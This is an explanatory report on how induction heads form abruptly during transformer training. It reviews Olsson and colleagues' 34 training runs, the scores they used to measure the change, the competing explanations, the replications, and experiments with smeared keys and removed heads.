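# Phase changes in transformer training: the sudden emergence of induction heads and the abilities that follow

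## What an induction head is and why its formation could be sudden

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, Claude and nearly all other large language models. When the current word has already appeared earlier in a text, the head finds what followed it there and makes the model more likely to predict the same continuation. Transformers with two or more layers acquire these heads during a short period early in training, and over the same period they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Researchers call this a phase change. It interests them partly because abrupt changes in a model's abilities are hard to prepare for, and this is one of the few they can connect to specific parts of the network.

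The idea comes from two papers by researchers at Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used the weights of very small models to work out how induction heads operate, and credited Chris Olah with discovering them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training, described the phase change, and argued that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning in models of any size.

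### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 nats if it was one half, and 4.6 nats if it was 1 in 100. Because the loss is logarithmic, lowering it by a fixed amount multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, so a drop of 0.4 nats means the model gave the right token roughly 1.5 times the probability.

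In each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the average loss, and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to lower that loss. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, or about a million tokens per step. The models' context window, the longest text they could process at once, was 8,192 tokens.

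Inside the model, each position in the text has its own vector, 768 numbers long in those small models, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. A series of layers then each read the vectors, compute something, and add the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out. A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, often called the MLP. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information from one position to another. The 2021 analysis left out the feed-forward parts to keep the mathematics manageable. This is a large simplification, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

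The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream, a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position *i* should draw on an earlier position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*. That gives a score *s*, large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

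weight on position *j* = exp(*s_j*) / (sum of exp(*s_k*) over all positions *k* up to and including *i*)

The head then averages the values using these attention weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position *i*. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. These two parts have separate learned parameters, and one can work well while the other is useless.

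### The induction circuit on four words

Suppose a model is given the text "Mrs Dursley slept. Mrs" and must predict what follows the second "Mrs". For simplicity, this example treats each word as a single token and ignores the full stop, although real tokenizers would split "Dursley" into pieces. Two heads in different layers work together to make the prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about that token into the current position. After it has run, the vector at "Dursley" contains both the identity of the token itself and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.

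The induction head is in a later layer than the previous-token head. At the second "Mrs", it forms a query from the current token and compares it with keys built from the previous-token head's output, which records the token before each position. The query matches the key at "Dursley", which follows the first "Mrs", so the head attends there. It then copies the attended token toward the output through its values, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

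The strength of the head's attention depends on the match score. Suppose the score is *s* at "Dursley" and 0 at the other three positions.

| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Weight if *s* = 0 | Weight if *s* = 1 | Weight if *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Dursley | preceded by Mrs | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 3 | slept | preceded by Dursley | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
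| 4 | Mrs | preceded by slept | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.007 |

At *s* = 0, the head averages over all the tokens and copies none in particular. At *s* = 1, the attention weight is e / (e + 3) = 2.72 / 5.72, or 0.48. At *s* = 5, it is 148.4 / 151.4, or 0.98.

The rule applies whether or not "Dursley" is a sensible next word. It works on any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers test for induction heads on random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying, which it must show on a repeated random sequence. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. In copying, its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. The rule can also produce errors. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry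 Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice before "Mrs Potter" does, and Olsson and colleagues found that one of their models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the phase change.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this two-step account in a replication that Olsson and colleagues printed with their paper. He swapped idealised heads into two-layer attention-only models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention scores with a perfect "always attend one back" pattern recovered 99% of the loss that the model suffers when the head is missing. An idealised induction head that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Letting it also match on the last two tokens added another 10%. The account is therefore nearly complete for the first head and right in outline for the second, with perhaps a quarter of the second head's contribution unexplained.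 Some of that remainder is probably looser matching.

Induction heads can also work in another way. In GPT-2, an older public model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit that uses token positions. The earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and retrieves their positions, and the induction head shifts those positions forward by one. The behaviour is the same, and it still depends on two heads in sequence.

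### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" depends only on the token "Dursley" and its position. The information that matters for induction, that "Mrs" comes before "Dursley", is at the previous position, and no other head can move it over in time because all heads in a layer run in parallel on the same input. The head could easily attend to the earlier "Mrs" instead, but then it would copy information about "Mrs" rather than about the token that followed.

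One-layer models have a cruder substitute. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of word-pair statistics plus a set of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Many of these rules copy from the context. If " Ralph" occurred earlier as a single token and the current token is the fragment "R", a head can attend back to " Ralph" and raise "alph". But the model must have learned from its training data that "alph" can plausibly follow "R", whereas an induction head can copy without the model having learned that pairing. The skip-trigram format also forces certain mistakes. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table determines where the head attends and a separate table determines what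 it outputs.

The impossibility has limits, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) made precise in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their proof borrows a puzzle from communication theory. Alice has a string of *k* bits, and Bob knows the position of one of them. Alice may send Bob a single message, after which he must say what that bit is. Since Alice does not know which bit he wants, her message must be at least *k* bits long. The puzzle becomes an induction task when Alice's bits are written into a text, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants and a filler token before each of the others. The text ends with another question mark, so the correct induction answer is Bob's bit.

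If a one-layer transformer could produce that answer, Alice and Bob could use it to solve their problem. The attention output at the last position is a ratio of sums over positions, and Alice's tokens enter only through a few subtotals per head. She can compute and send these subtotals, and Bob can compute the rest. The length of her message would be proportional to the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. Since her message must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, so must that product. A two-layer transformer can produce the answer with a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension, and only its precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the length. The paper calls this gap "exponential", referring to the difference between *n* and log *n*.

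The bound does not rule out a sufficiently wide single layer. In the proof's generic transformer, the final decoding step may be any function, so it could read off the answer if the layer were wide enough to carry the whole text to the last position. The required sizes are realistic. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 147,000, far above what the bound requires for a window of 8,192 tokens. So the theorem does not explain why the one-layer models of the 2022 study never formed induction heads. The better explanation is the one about keys, together with the fact that real models read out their predictions with a simple linear map, which cannot perform an arbitrary lookup. Training results seem to fit this explanation. Sanford and colleagues report that earlier experimenters found it hard to get one-layer transformers to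 learn an induction task that two-layer ones could learn.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward blocks is enough to implement the basic induction rule.

### Two things called in-context learning

The 2022 paper linked induction heads to in-context learning. Much of the later disagreement arises because "in-context learning" has two meanings. In both, the model's weights stay fixed and only its input text changes.

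Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" in its broad sense, to mean the tendency of loss to fall at later positions in a text. A model has more context when predicting the 500th token than the 50th, and if it uses that context well, its loss will be lower at the 500th. Their measure compares the average loss at these two positions. They admit that the choice of positions is somewhat arbitrary and that the measure cannot isolate any particular behaviour, since it combines the effects of everything in the context that might help, from a repeated surname to signs that the text is in French. This report uses the measure's later name, token-loss difference, with the sign chosen so that a larger value means more benefit from context.

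When most people talk about in-context learning, they have its narrow meaning in mind. A prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word for the model to translate. Few-shot accuracy measures this ability as the share of such queries that the model gets right.

An induction head could improve one measure of in-context learning without improving the other. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the answer "small" never appears, so a head that can only repeat what followed an earlier occurrence has nothing to copy. The same head would be very helpful for predicting text in a long novel full of recurring names. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two measures in 12 models and concluded that they capture different phenomena, with few-shot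 accuracy depending mostly on a different set of heads, the function vector heads. This does not refute the 2022 paper on its own measure, but the claim that "induction heads drive in-context learning" can't be judged true or false without specifying the measure.

Olsson and colleagues' larger hypothesis involves a fuzzy form of induction, in which the head matches tokens that are merely similar to the current one and promotes something similar to what followed them. Translation could then be a case of induction across languages. For large models, they supported this hypothesis only with suggestive examples.

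### What "phase change" means here

"Phase change" here means only that the model's behaviour and internal structure both shift abruptly within a short stretch of training, and change much more slowly before and after it. Olsson and colleagues tentatively compared the event to ice melting, but the comparison should not be given much weight, because their argument doesn't use temperature or free energy and doesn't rest on any theorem from physics. Many authors write "phase transition" instead, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses the two terms and "emergence" interchangeably.

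Loose references to "the phase transition" in attention can mislead, because they could mean the formation of induction heads or another shift during training. For example, many heads eventually put much of their attention on the first token, whatever the text contains. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked this pattern alongside induction in two models that used about a billion parameters per token and trained on the same data. Induction circuits reached their final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. The first-token pattern was only half developed at 264 billion tokens in one model, where it arrived sharply, and at 419 billion in the other, where it arrived gradually.

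The induction phase change is abrupt over training time, as seen when one model is measured repeatedly while it trains. Much of the public discussion of sudden AI capabilities is about abruptness over model size, where researchers compare finished models from separate training runs and find that small ones fail at a task such as multi-digit addition while large ones succeed. Neither kind of abruptness implies the other. If every model in a family goes through the same change early in training, the finished models all have the ability and a plot against size shows no jump. Induction heads nearly fit this case, because the only jump with size is between one layer and two. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the closest relative of their finding to be "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and then, much later in the same run, comes to handle new ones.

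### Why the circuit could arrive all at once

Training changes weights in tiny increments, so an abrupt result needs some explanation. Two features of the circuit point toward one.

The softmax is part of the reason the formation could be sudden. In the four-word example, a match score of 1 moved the weight from 0.25 to 0.48. The same score has less effect in a longer text, where more positions share the weight. With 512 positions, one match and zeros elsewhere, a score of 1 gives the matching position a weight of about half a percent, a score of 4 gives it 10 percent, and a score of 8 gives it 85 percent. If the score rose at a steady rate, it would have almost no effect for some time, and then the matching position would gain most of the weight within a fairly short interval.

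The other feature is that each part is of little use without the others. *Induction*, a teaching page by Demidov and Goswami (2024), lists three parts, following an experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by Aditya Singh and colleagues (2024): attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries to keys in the induction head, and copying the attended token to the output. As an illustration, suppose the circuit's benefit is the product of how well each part works. With all three parts at 10 percent of full strength, the benefit is 0.1 percent of its final value. Perfecting one part while the others stay at 10 percent raises it only to 1 percent. Since training strengthens a part according to how much that would reduce the loss, all three would improve very slowly at first, and each gain would then speed up the others.

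An objection to this picture is that some of the parts are useful by themselves. Knowing the previous token as well as the current one helps with ordinary prediction, and so does copying. Elhage and colleagues found both in one-layer models, where no induction circuit can use them. A few heads attended mainly by position, including one that attended to the present or the previous token, and 10 of 12 heads in one model appeared to be copying. If two-layer models also learn these parts early because they are useful alone, then just before the phase change they would mainly lack the matching step, the connection through which the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. This order of events is a guess, because the evidence comes from one-layer models at the end of training, and two-layer models partway through may differ.

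## The 34 training runs in which the change was found, and how it was measured

Chris Olah first noticed the phase change as a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He looked for the largest changes in the losses on individual tokens and connected the bump to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then led the effort to collect the same measurements from many more models. Olsson and colleagues eventually had 34 training runs, and many later papers on induction heads reuse the measures they devised for them.

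In most of these runs, the researchers trained a model without intervening, saved checkpoints, and then measured each one. These measurements can establish that several things happened at the same time, and in which models, but they are much weaker evidence of which caused which.

### The models and their checkpoints

All 34 models are decoder-only transformers, the standard design in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. They belong to four series.

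| Series | Layers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 | The simplest case, with no feed-forward parts |
| Small, with feed-forward parts | 1 to 6 | The same depths in the standard design |
| Full-scale | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 | Ordinary models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Smeared-key | 1 and 2 | An altered design in which one layer is enough for induction |

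The small models had 12 heads per layer regardless of depth. They trained on filtered web pages and books, with about 10 percent Python code. Each had 200 checkpoints, spaced 50 steps (about 50 million tokens) apart. The full-scale models, which were also used in other research projects at Anthropic, had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each because the step number doubled between checkpoints (32, 64, 128 and so on).

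Each model had a single run, and all the models on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so the 34 runs aren't independent trials. If one odd stretch of text had set off the change, every model training on that dataset would have met it at the same point. Olsson and colleagues partly dealt with this by training another set of small models on books alone, and the change developed in the same way. The one-layer models are also evidence against this explanation, since they read the same texts in the same order and did not change. Aoyama and colleagues later trained a small GPT-2 model in six configurations with three random seeds each, and the emergence point varied very little between seeds.

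### Scores for individual heads

Olsson and colleagues tested attention heads on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. They excluded the most and least common tokens.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that a head gives to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Aoyama and colleagues write it out for a sequence of *n* random tokens shown twice:

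prefix-matching score = (1/*n*) × sum of *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1) over *i* from *n* + 1 to 2*n*

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*. The token at position *i* in the second copy also appeared at *i* − *n*, so *i* − *n* + 1 is the position right after its earlier occurrence. With *n* = 50, the length they normally use, a head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014, while a perfect induction head would score 1. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Meta's Llama-3-8B, a larger public model, about 3 percent of the heads score 0.3 or higher, and the highest scores reach 0.98.

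(The original definition is confusing on this point. Read literally, its current wording picks out the token before the earlier occurrence. The explanation right after it, and the later formulas, make clear that the token after it is meant.)

The copying score tests what a head does with the token it attends to. A model's output begins as one raw score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. Each head adds something to every logit. Olsson and colleagues computed this addition, subtracted its average, and set negative values to zero, so that only the tokens the head promotes remained. They then took the ratio *r* of the amount for the attended token to the amount for all tokens in the sample. By their account *r* runs from 0 to 0.5, and they stretched it to a scale from −1 to 1:

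copying score = 4*r* − 1

The copying score counts only what a head adds to the output directly, so it misses any contribution that a later layer has to process first. One head in the 40-layer model helps with translation between English, French and German. It has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers do the remaining processing. In the full-scale models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right place but then promote other tokens, and the paper does not explain why.

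A high prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee that a head is an induction head, but it's usually a good sign, because most heads with high scores also copy. Aoyama and colleagues found prefix matching and copying so closely correlated that they report mainly prefix matching.

Two more measures concern the earlier head in the circuit. The previous-token score is a head's average attention from each position to the one just before it, on ordinary training text. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues also calculated from the weights whether a later head can use the output of a previous-token head. For any two tokens A and B, the weights determine how strongly a head at A attends to a position that B precedes. These numbers form a square table whose diagonal holds the cases where A and B are the same token. A large diagonal sum, or trace, means the head attends strongly to positions just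 after earlier copies of the current token. Because a model can have several earlier heads, the calculation combines their tables, giving more weight to heads with higher previous-token scores. The trace agreed well with the prefix-matching score, which is some evidence that the test on random tokens detects the intended mechanism.

### Measures of the whole model

The token-loss difference is

token-loss difference = *L*(50) − *L*(500)

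where *L*(*i*) is the average loss at position *i* over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. By token 50 such basic facts as the language and the type of document have become clear, and token 500 is near the end of the test text. Olsson and colleagues also looked at every position and plotted how fast the loss falls for each fixed percentage of extra context. Before the change, the loss largely stops improving at around token 50. After it, the loss goes on improving well past that point. This also shows that the choice of 50 and 500 suits the phenomenon very well, as the measure begins just where the untransformed model runs out of improvement.

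The paper gives no formula for the loss bump, but its description in terms of convexity implies one. A loss curve normally flattens as it falls, so each stretch of training helps less than the one before. If *A*(*t*) is the average loss at checkpoint *t*, and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, this means

*A*(*t* + 1) − 2*A*(*t*) + *A*(*t* − 1) ≥ 0

When the bump begins, the curve steepens for a while and the expression turns negative. Olsson and colleagues probably overstate the case when they call this the only place in training where the curve isn't convex, because they also mention a slight deviation where they reduced weight decay (a pull on the weights toward zero) and an unexplained loss spike in the six-layer model with feed-forward parts.

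Their last measure plots a model's training as a path on a plane. They took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on it at every checkpoint, so that each checkpoint became a list of 10,000 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction in this 10,000-dimensional space along which the checkpoints differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining difference. A checkpoint's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the plane. For the small models, they analyzed 2,400 checkpoints from 12 models together.

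Subtracting the list of losses at the start of the phase change from the list at the end, and scaling the result to length 1, gives the direction in which the model's predictions moved. Olsson and colleagues used this "before-and-after vector" to test whether removing a head moves the predictions back in the opposite direction.

### What changed together

In the models with two or more layers, these measures changed during the same stretch of early training, which Olsson and colleagues put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats before this window and about 0.4 nats after it, where it stayed for the rest of the run. They estimate that more than 75 percent of the final difference arose in this window, so it must typically have started at 0.1 nats or less. Over the same period, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly, the loss curve had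 its bump, and the path in the component plot turned sharply.

In the ordinary one-layer models, no induction heads formed, the token-loss difference stayed low, the loss curve had no bump and the path did not turn. Among the small models, the loss of the deeper ones first diverges from that of the one-layer model at the phase change.

The change is probably large, because it is visible in a loss curve that averages over many thousands of tokens of all kinds. Learning arithmetic would hardly affect this average because so little text depends on arithmetic, whereas names, phrases and word fragments recur in almost any document.

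Olsson and colleagues chose the window's boundaries from the rate at which the token-loss difference was changing, so the sharp rise in that measure inside the window is partly a result of their choice. The evidence for a joint event is that the other measures also changed in the window.

The paper also gives two ranges for when the change happens. The main text puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the technical details give approximately 1 to 3 billion for the small models. (One copy of the web edition by Olsson and colleagues has lost the dash and reads "13 billion", which can't be right, since the small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens in total. Aoyama and colleagues also cite the range as 1 to 3 billion.) The two ranges overlap only slightly. The lower one is probably the better guide to the small models, since it appears alongside the details of their training, and the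 higher one may suit the full-scale models better. Even the lower range spans 2 billion tokens, a fifth of a small model's training run. If one model took that long to change, the change was abrupt only in a relative sense, but the range could also reflect differences between models that each changed faster.

Neither range holds for other training setups. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) place the change at about 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models they trained, and at about 2 billion in the Pythia models, a public family with many early checkpoints. The number of tokens per training step accounts for much of this spread. Some of it could also come from how researchers date the change. Aoyama and Wilcox take the first checkpoint at which a score passes a fixed threshold, while Aoyama and colleagues fit straight segments to the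 prefix-matching curve and take the first bend.

The change looks like part of a sequence when measured more finely. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of one language model into five stages, using an estimate of how freely the weights could vary without raising the loss. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. One would expect this order if a model first learns the parts that are useful alone and later connects them, though the evidence comes from a single model.

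### Two tokens from Harry Potter

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were at tokens that occur several times in the passage.

"The Dursleys" appears repeatedly and is split into four tokens, the last being "leys". The loss on one later occurrence of "leys" fell sharply during the change. The passage also contains the singular "Dursley", so there might be more than one possible continuation for a head that matched only on the fragment "urs". Matching on several preceding tokens would help here, and induction heads that do this were often observed.

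The other token is the "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", which the model became worse at predicting because by the end of the phase change it predicted the "D" of "Dursley" there instead. This error is better evidence of copying than the improvement is. A model that had become better at language, or at keeping track of a document's topic, would also predict "leys" more confidently, but it would be unlikely to get worse at "Potter". A model that has begun to copy whatever followed last time should do both. The error doesn't show which part of the network does the copying. Olsson and colleagues describe the passage as a single anecdote, useful for intuition.

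### Accuracy rises later than attention

Whether a change looks early or late, and how sharp it looks, depends partly on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues followed four of them in a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. Two were scores for single heads, prefix matching and a version of the copying score that they call logit attribution. The other two apply to the whole model, again on a random sequence shown twice:

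accuracy = share of positions in the second copy where the model ranks the correct token first

mean rank = average place of the correct token when the model orders its whole vocabulary by probability

All four changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the rest because it counts only the cases where the correct token ranks first. Suppose that at successive checkpoints the correct token rises from rank 25,000 among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary to rank 500, then 2, and finally 1. The mean rank records nearly all of this progress before the last step, while accuracy stays at zero until the last step and then jumps to one. A researcher with only the accuracy curve would date the change too late and could easily miss the earlier improvement.

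### What else could explain the coincidence

Olsson and colleagues think it highly improbable that such sharp changes would coincide by chance in so many models, and this seems right even though the models shared training data. Some causal connection almost certainly exists. The simplest one they propose is that induction heads, once formed, produce most of the in-context learning measured by the token-loss difference. But they rate this line of evidence as only "medium" and correlational for every class of model, and they list several reasons for caution.

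The full-scale models' checkpoints are too far apart to show precisely how sharp the change was. Step 2,048 came at 2.15 billion tokens, and with steps of constant size the next two checkpoints fall at 4.3 and 8.6 billion. That leaves one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and there may be none for the 24- and 40-layer models, whose steps grew larger after step 2,048. If a score is low at one checkpoint and high at the next, the rise could have taken the whole interval or a small part of it. Two measures that rose a billion tokens apart could also look simultaneous. The small models had about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, so the evidence that the change was abrupt and simultaneous comes from them. The full-scale runs do show that the same things happen early in large models, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through training.

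The component plot for the full-scale models is particularly suspect. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that even a random walk, whose steps are pure chance, makes a smooth curve when plotted on its principal components. After *t* of *n* steps, its position on component *k* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). If *x* is the cosine for the first component, the cosine for the second is 2*x*² − 1, so the path on those two components is a parabola that turns around exactly halfway through the walk. For this reason, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns against reading meaning into turning points in such plots unless another measurement supports them.

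The full-scale series has 15 checkpoints, and the middle one is at step 4,096, or about 4.3 billion tokens. That is inside the window, so a turn there might have appeared without any phase change. The comparison is rough, because training is not a random walk and all six models share one set of components. This objection is weaker for the small models. Their checkpoints are evenly spaced, so the halfway point is 5 billion tokens, well after the 1 to 3 billion range, and the one-layer models in the same analysis didn't turn.

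Scheduled changes in training are another possible cause. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, rose during a warm-up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues write in their main argument that the window doesn't seem to correspond to any such change, but they acknowledge in the technical details that the warm-up overlaps with it in the small models. They also reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, which is well after the lower range for the phase change and at the edge of the higher one. Neither scheduled change can be sufficient to cause the phase change, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change. The warm-up could still affect when the phase change happens.

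The hardest objection to dismiss is that induction heads may be one result of a broader change. An induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, so the phase change may be when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Several mechanisms would then become possible together, and induction heads would merely be the ones researchers knew how to detect. One-layer models can't settle this because they can't combine heads across layers at all. The objection is stronger for larger models, which have more heads and so more room for other combinations.

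Some evidence suggests that other specialised heads appear around this time. Aoyama and Wilcox track induction heads alongside heads that attend along grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object, and treat the rise of both as one early transition. If several kinds of head improve a model's use of context at the same moment, observation alone cannot separate their contributions. Olsson and colleagues went on to intervene by altering the architecture and removing individual heads.

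### Why the score is nearly the same at every size

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, and it stays about the same with further training. Olsson and colleagues found this strange, since most abilities improve with size and training. To check whether the result came from their choice of positions, they compared the loss at the final token of the context, number 8,192, with the loss at various earlier tokens. The difference still varied only slightly between models, and small models did slightly better for some choices of the earlier token.

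Large models predict better than small ones at every position. They gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that all the models improve by a similar amount. The token-loss difference starts at token 50, so it leaves out the part of the context where size matters most.

Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.9 nats at token 50 to 3.5 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both have a token-loss difference of 0.4, but the large model has removed 15 percent of its remaining loss and the small one 10 percent. The large model's improvement was probably also harder to get, because it already predicts the easy tokens well by token 50. The authors suggest this as a partial explanation, but leave open why greater ability and greater difficulty should balance so closely.

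The puzzle weakens the case for induction heads as the lasting mechanism, so Olsson and colleagues consider their claim more solid for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training. A constant score could mean that the same heads do the same work until training ends, or that the mechanism changes, with new heads taking over as the remaining improvements get harder. Attention scores can change during training, as in an ordinary run in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), where many heads' prefix-matching scores spike early and then decay.

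The token-loss difference is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model has been through the phase change. It barely distinguishes a two-layer model from one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model can do far more with a prompt. Later experiments suggest that the measure mostly reflects copying, which would help explain why even a tiny model does so well on it.

### The two replications

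Olsson and colleagues published two outside replications with their paper. In Adam Scherlis's, which included the tests with idealised heads, the Redwood Research team reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, often with just one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The team also found that the previous-token head writes its information into a separate part of the residual stream, and that the induction head's matching step translates it back into the form in which the model normally represents tokens. The copying was slightly imprecise, so tokens similar in meaning to the copied one also got some support.

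Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the definition to public models that Anthropic had not trained. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. When he gave the models two copies of the Harry Potter paragraph, head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL attended from virtually every token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. The location also varied among Anthropic's own models. The induction heads were in the last layer of its attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the layers in its 24- and 40-layer models.

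Both replications support the account of what induction heads are and how common they are. Neither includes measurements taken during training, so they can't show whether the heads form suddenly. Researchers outside Anthropic later found evidence that they do, by training their own models or using public checkpoints.

Lieberum found that models trained on an artificial dataset easily learned induction with a context of only four tokens. Aoyama and colleagues later trained models on ordinary web text and found that no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. These results fit Lieberum's suspicion that the minimum length depends on how useful induction is for the data, since a repeated pair of tokens is rare in 16 tokens of ordinary prose.

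## Changing the architecture and removing heads

The training runs are consistent with two explanations. Induction heads may produce most of the gain from context, or they may be one result of a broader change in which a model learns to combine heads across layers. To distinguish between these explanations, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do induction, and they removed heads one at a time from their small models. Later researchers removed heads from much larger public models, and some concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mostly on heads other than induction heads.

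### Letting one layer do induction

In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "Dursley" contains no trace of the "Mrs" before it. Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with what they call the smeared-key architecture. Each head has one extra trainable number, α, and mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

new key at *j* = σ(α) × *k*(*j*) + (1 − σ(α)) × *k*(*j* − 1)

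The function σ maps α into the range from 0 to 1, so training can set the mixture anywhere between the previous token alone and the current token alone. The first token of a text keeps its own key.

Suppose that a query from "Mrs" scores 10 against the ordinary key of another "Mrs" and 0 against the key of any other word, and that training has brought σ(α) down to 0.1. An earlier "Mrs" in the middle of a text then scores only 1, while the "Dursley" right after it scores 9, so the head attends almost entirely to "Dursley". Because the values are not smeared, the head also copies "Dursley", which would otherwise take two heads working together.

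If induction heads are the main source of the gain from context, the phase change should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and perhaps earlier than usual in deeper ones. If they are only one of several sources, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, each with an ordinary model as a control. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change and its control did not. The two-layer one went through it earlier than its control. (Their main text claims an earlier gain for "two-layer and larger models", but they present only these two sizes.)

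A one-layer model cannot combine heads across layers, so the rival explanation, that learning to combine them causes the phase change, cannot account for the one-layer result. Smeared keys, which carry information about the previous token, were enough to produce the change. The earlier change in the two-layer model suggests that part of the time before an ordinary model's phase change goes to building the previous-token half of the circuit. That inference is less secure, because smeared keys could also help with predictions that have nothing to do with repetition. Neither result rules out further mechanisms in large models. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context.

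### Removing one head at a time

The simplest way to remove a head is to replace its output with zeros and let the rest of the model run as usual. But later heads compute their queries and keys from the residual stream, so the loss of one head can change where many others attend. Olsson and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a method they call pattern-preserving ablation:

1. Run the model on a text, save the attention weights of every head, and discard the predictions.
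2. Run the model on the same text again with one head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved attention weights.

Later heads still receive altered values, but they attend to the same places as before. Removing a previous-token head this way therefore leaves the induction head attending to the right token, even though it could not have found that token alone. The method measures a head's effect on the content of later computations but not on where later heads attend, so it probably understates the previous-token head's contribution.

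In an attention-only model, each head acts linearly once the attention weights are fixed. Apart from a rescaling step just before the output, removing a head then amounts to subtracting every term that contains it from the logits. The only term without a head depends on the current token alone, so all the gain from context must come from the heads, and their contributions are nearly additive.

In these models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads made the difference larger, so by this measure, damaging a model improved its in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If the damage is to general knowledge, context has more left to contribute. For example, suppose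 that removing a head raises the loss at token 50 from 3.9 to 4.1 nats and at token 500 from 3.5 to 3.6. The model is worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5.

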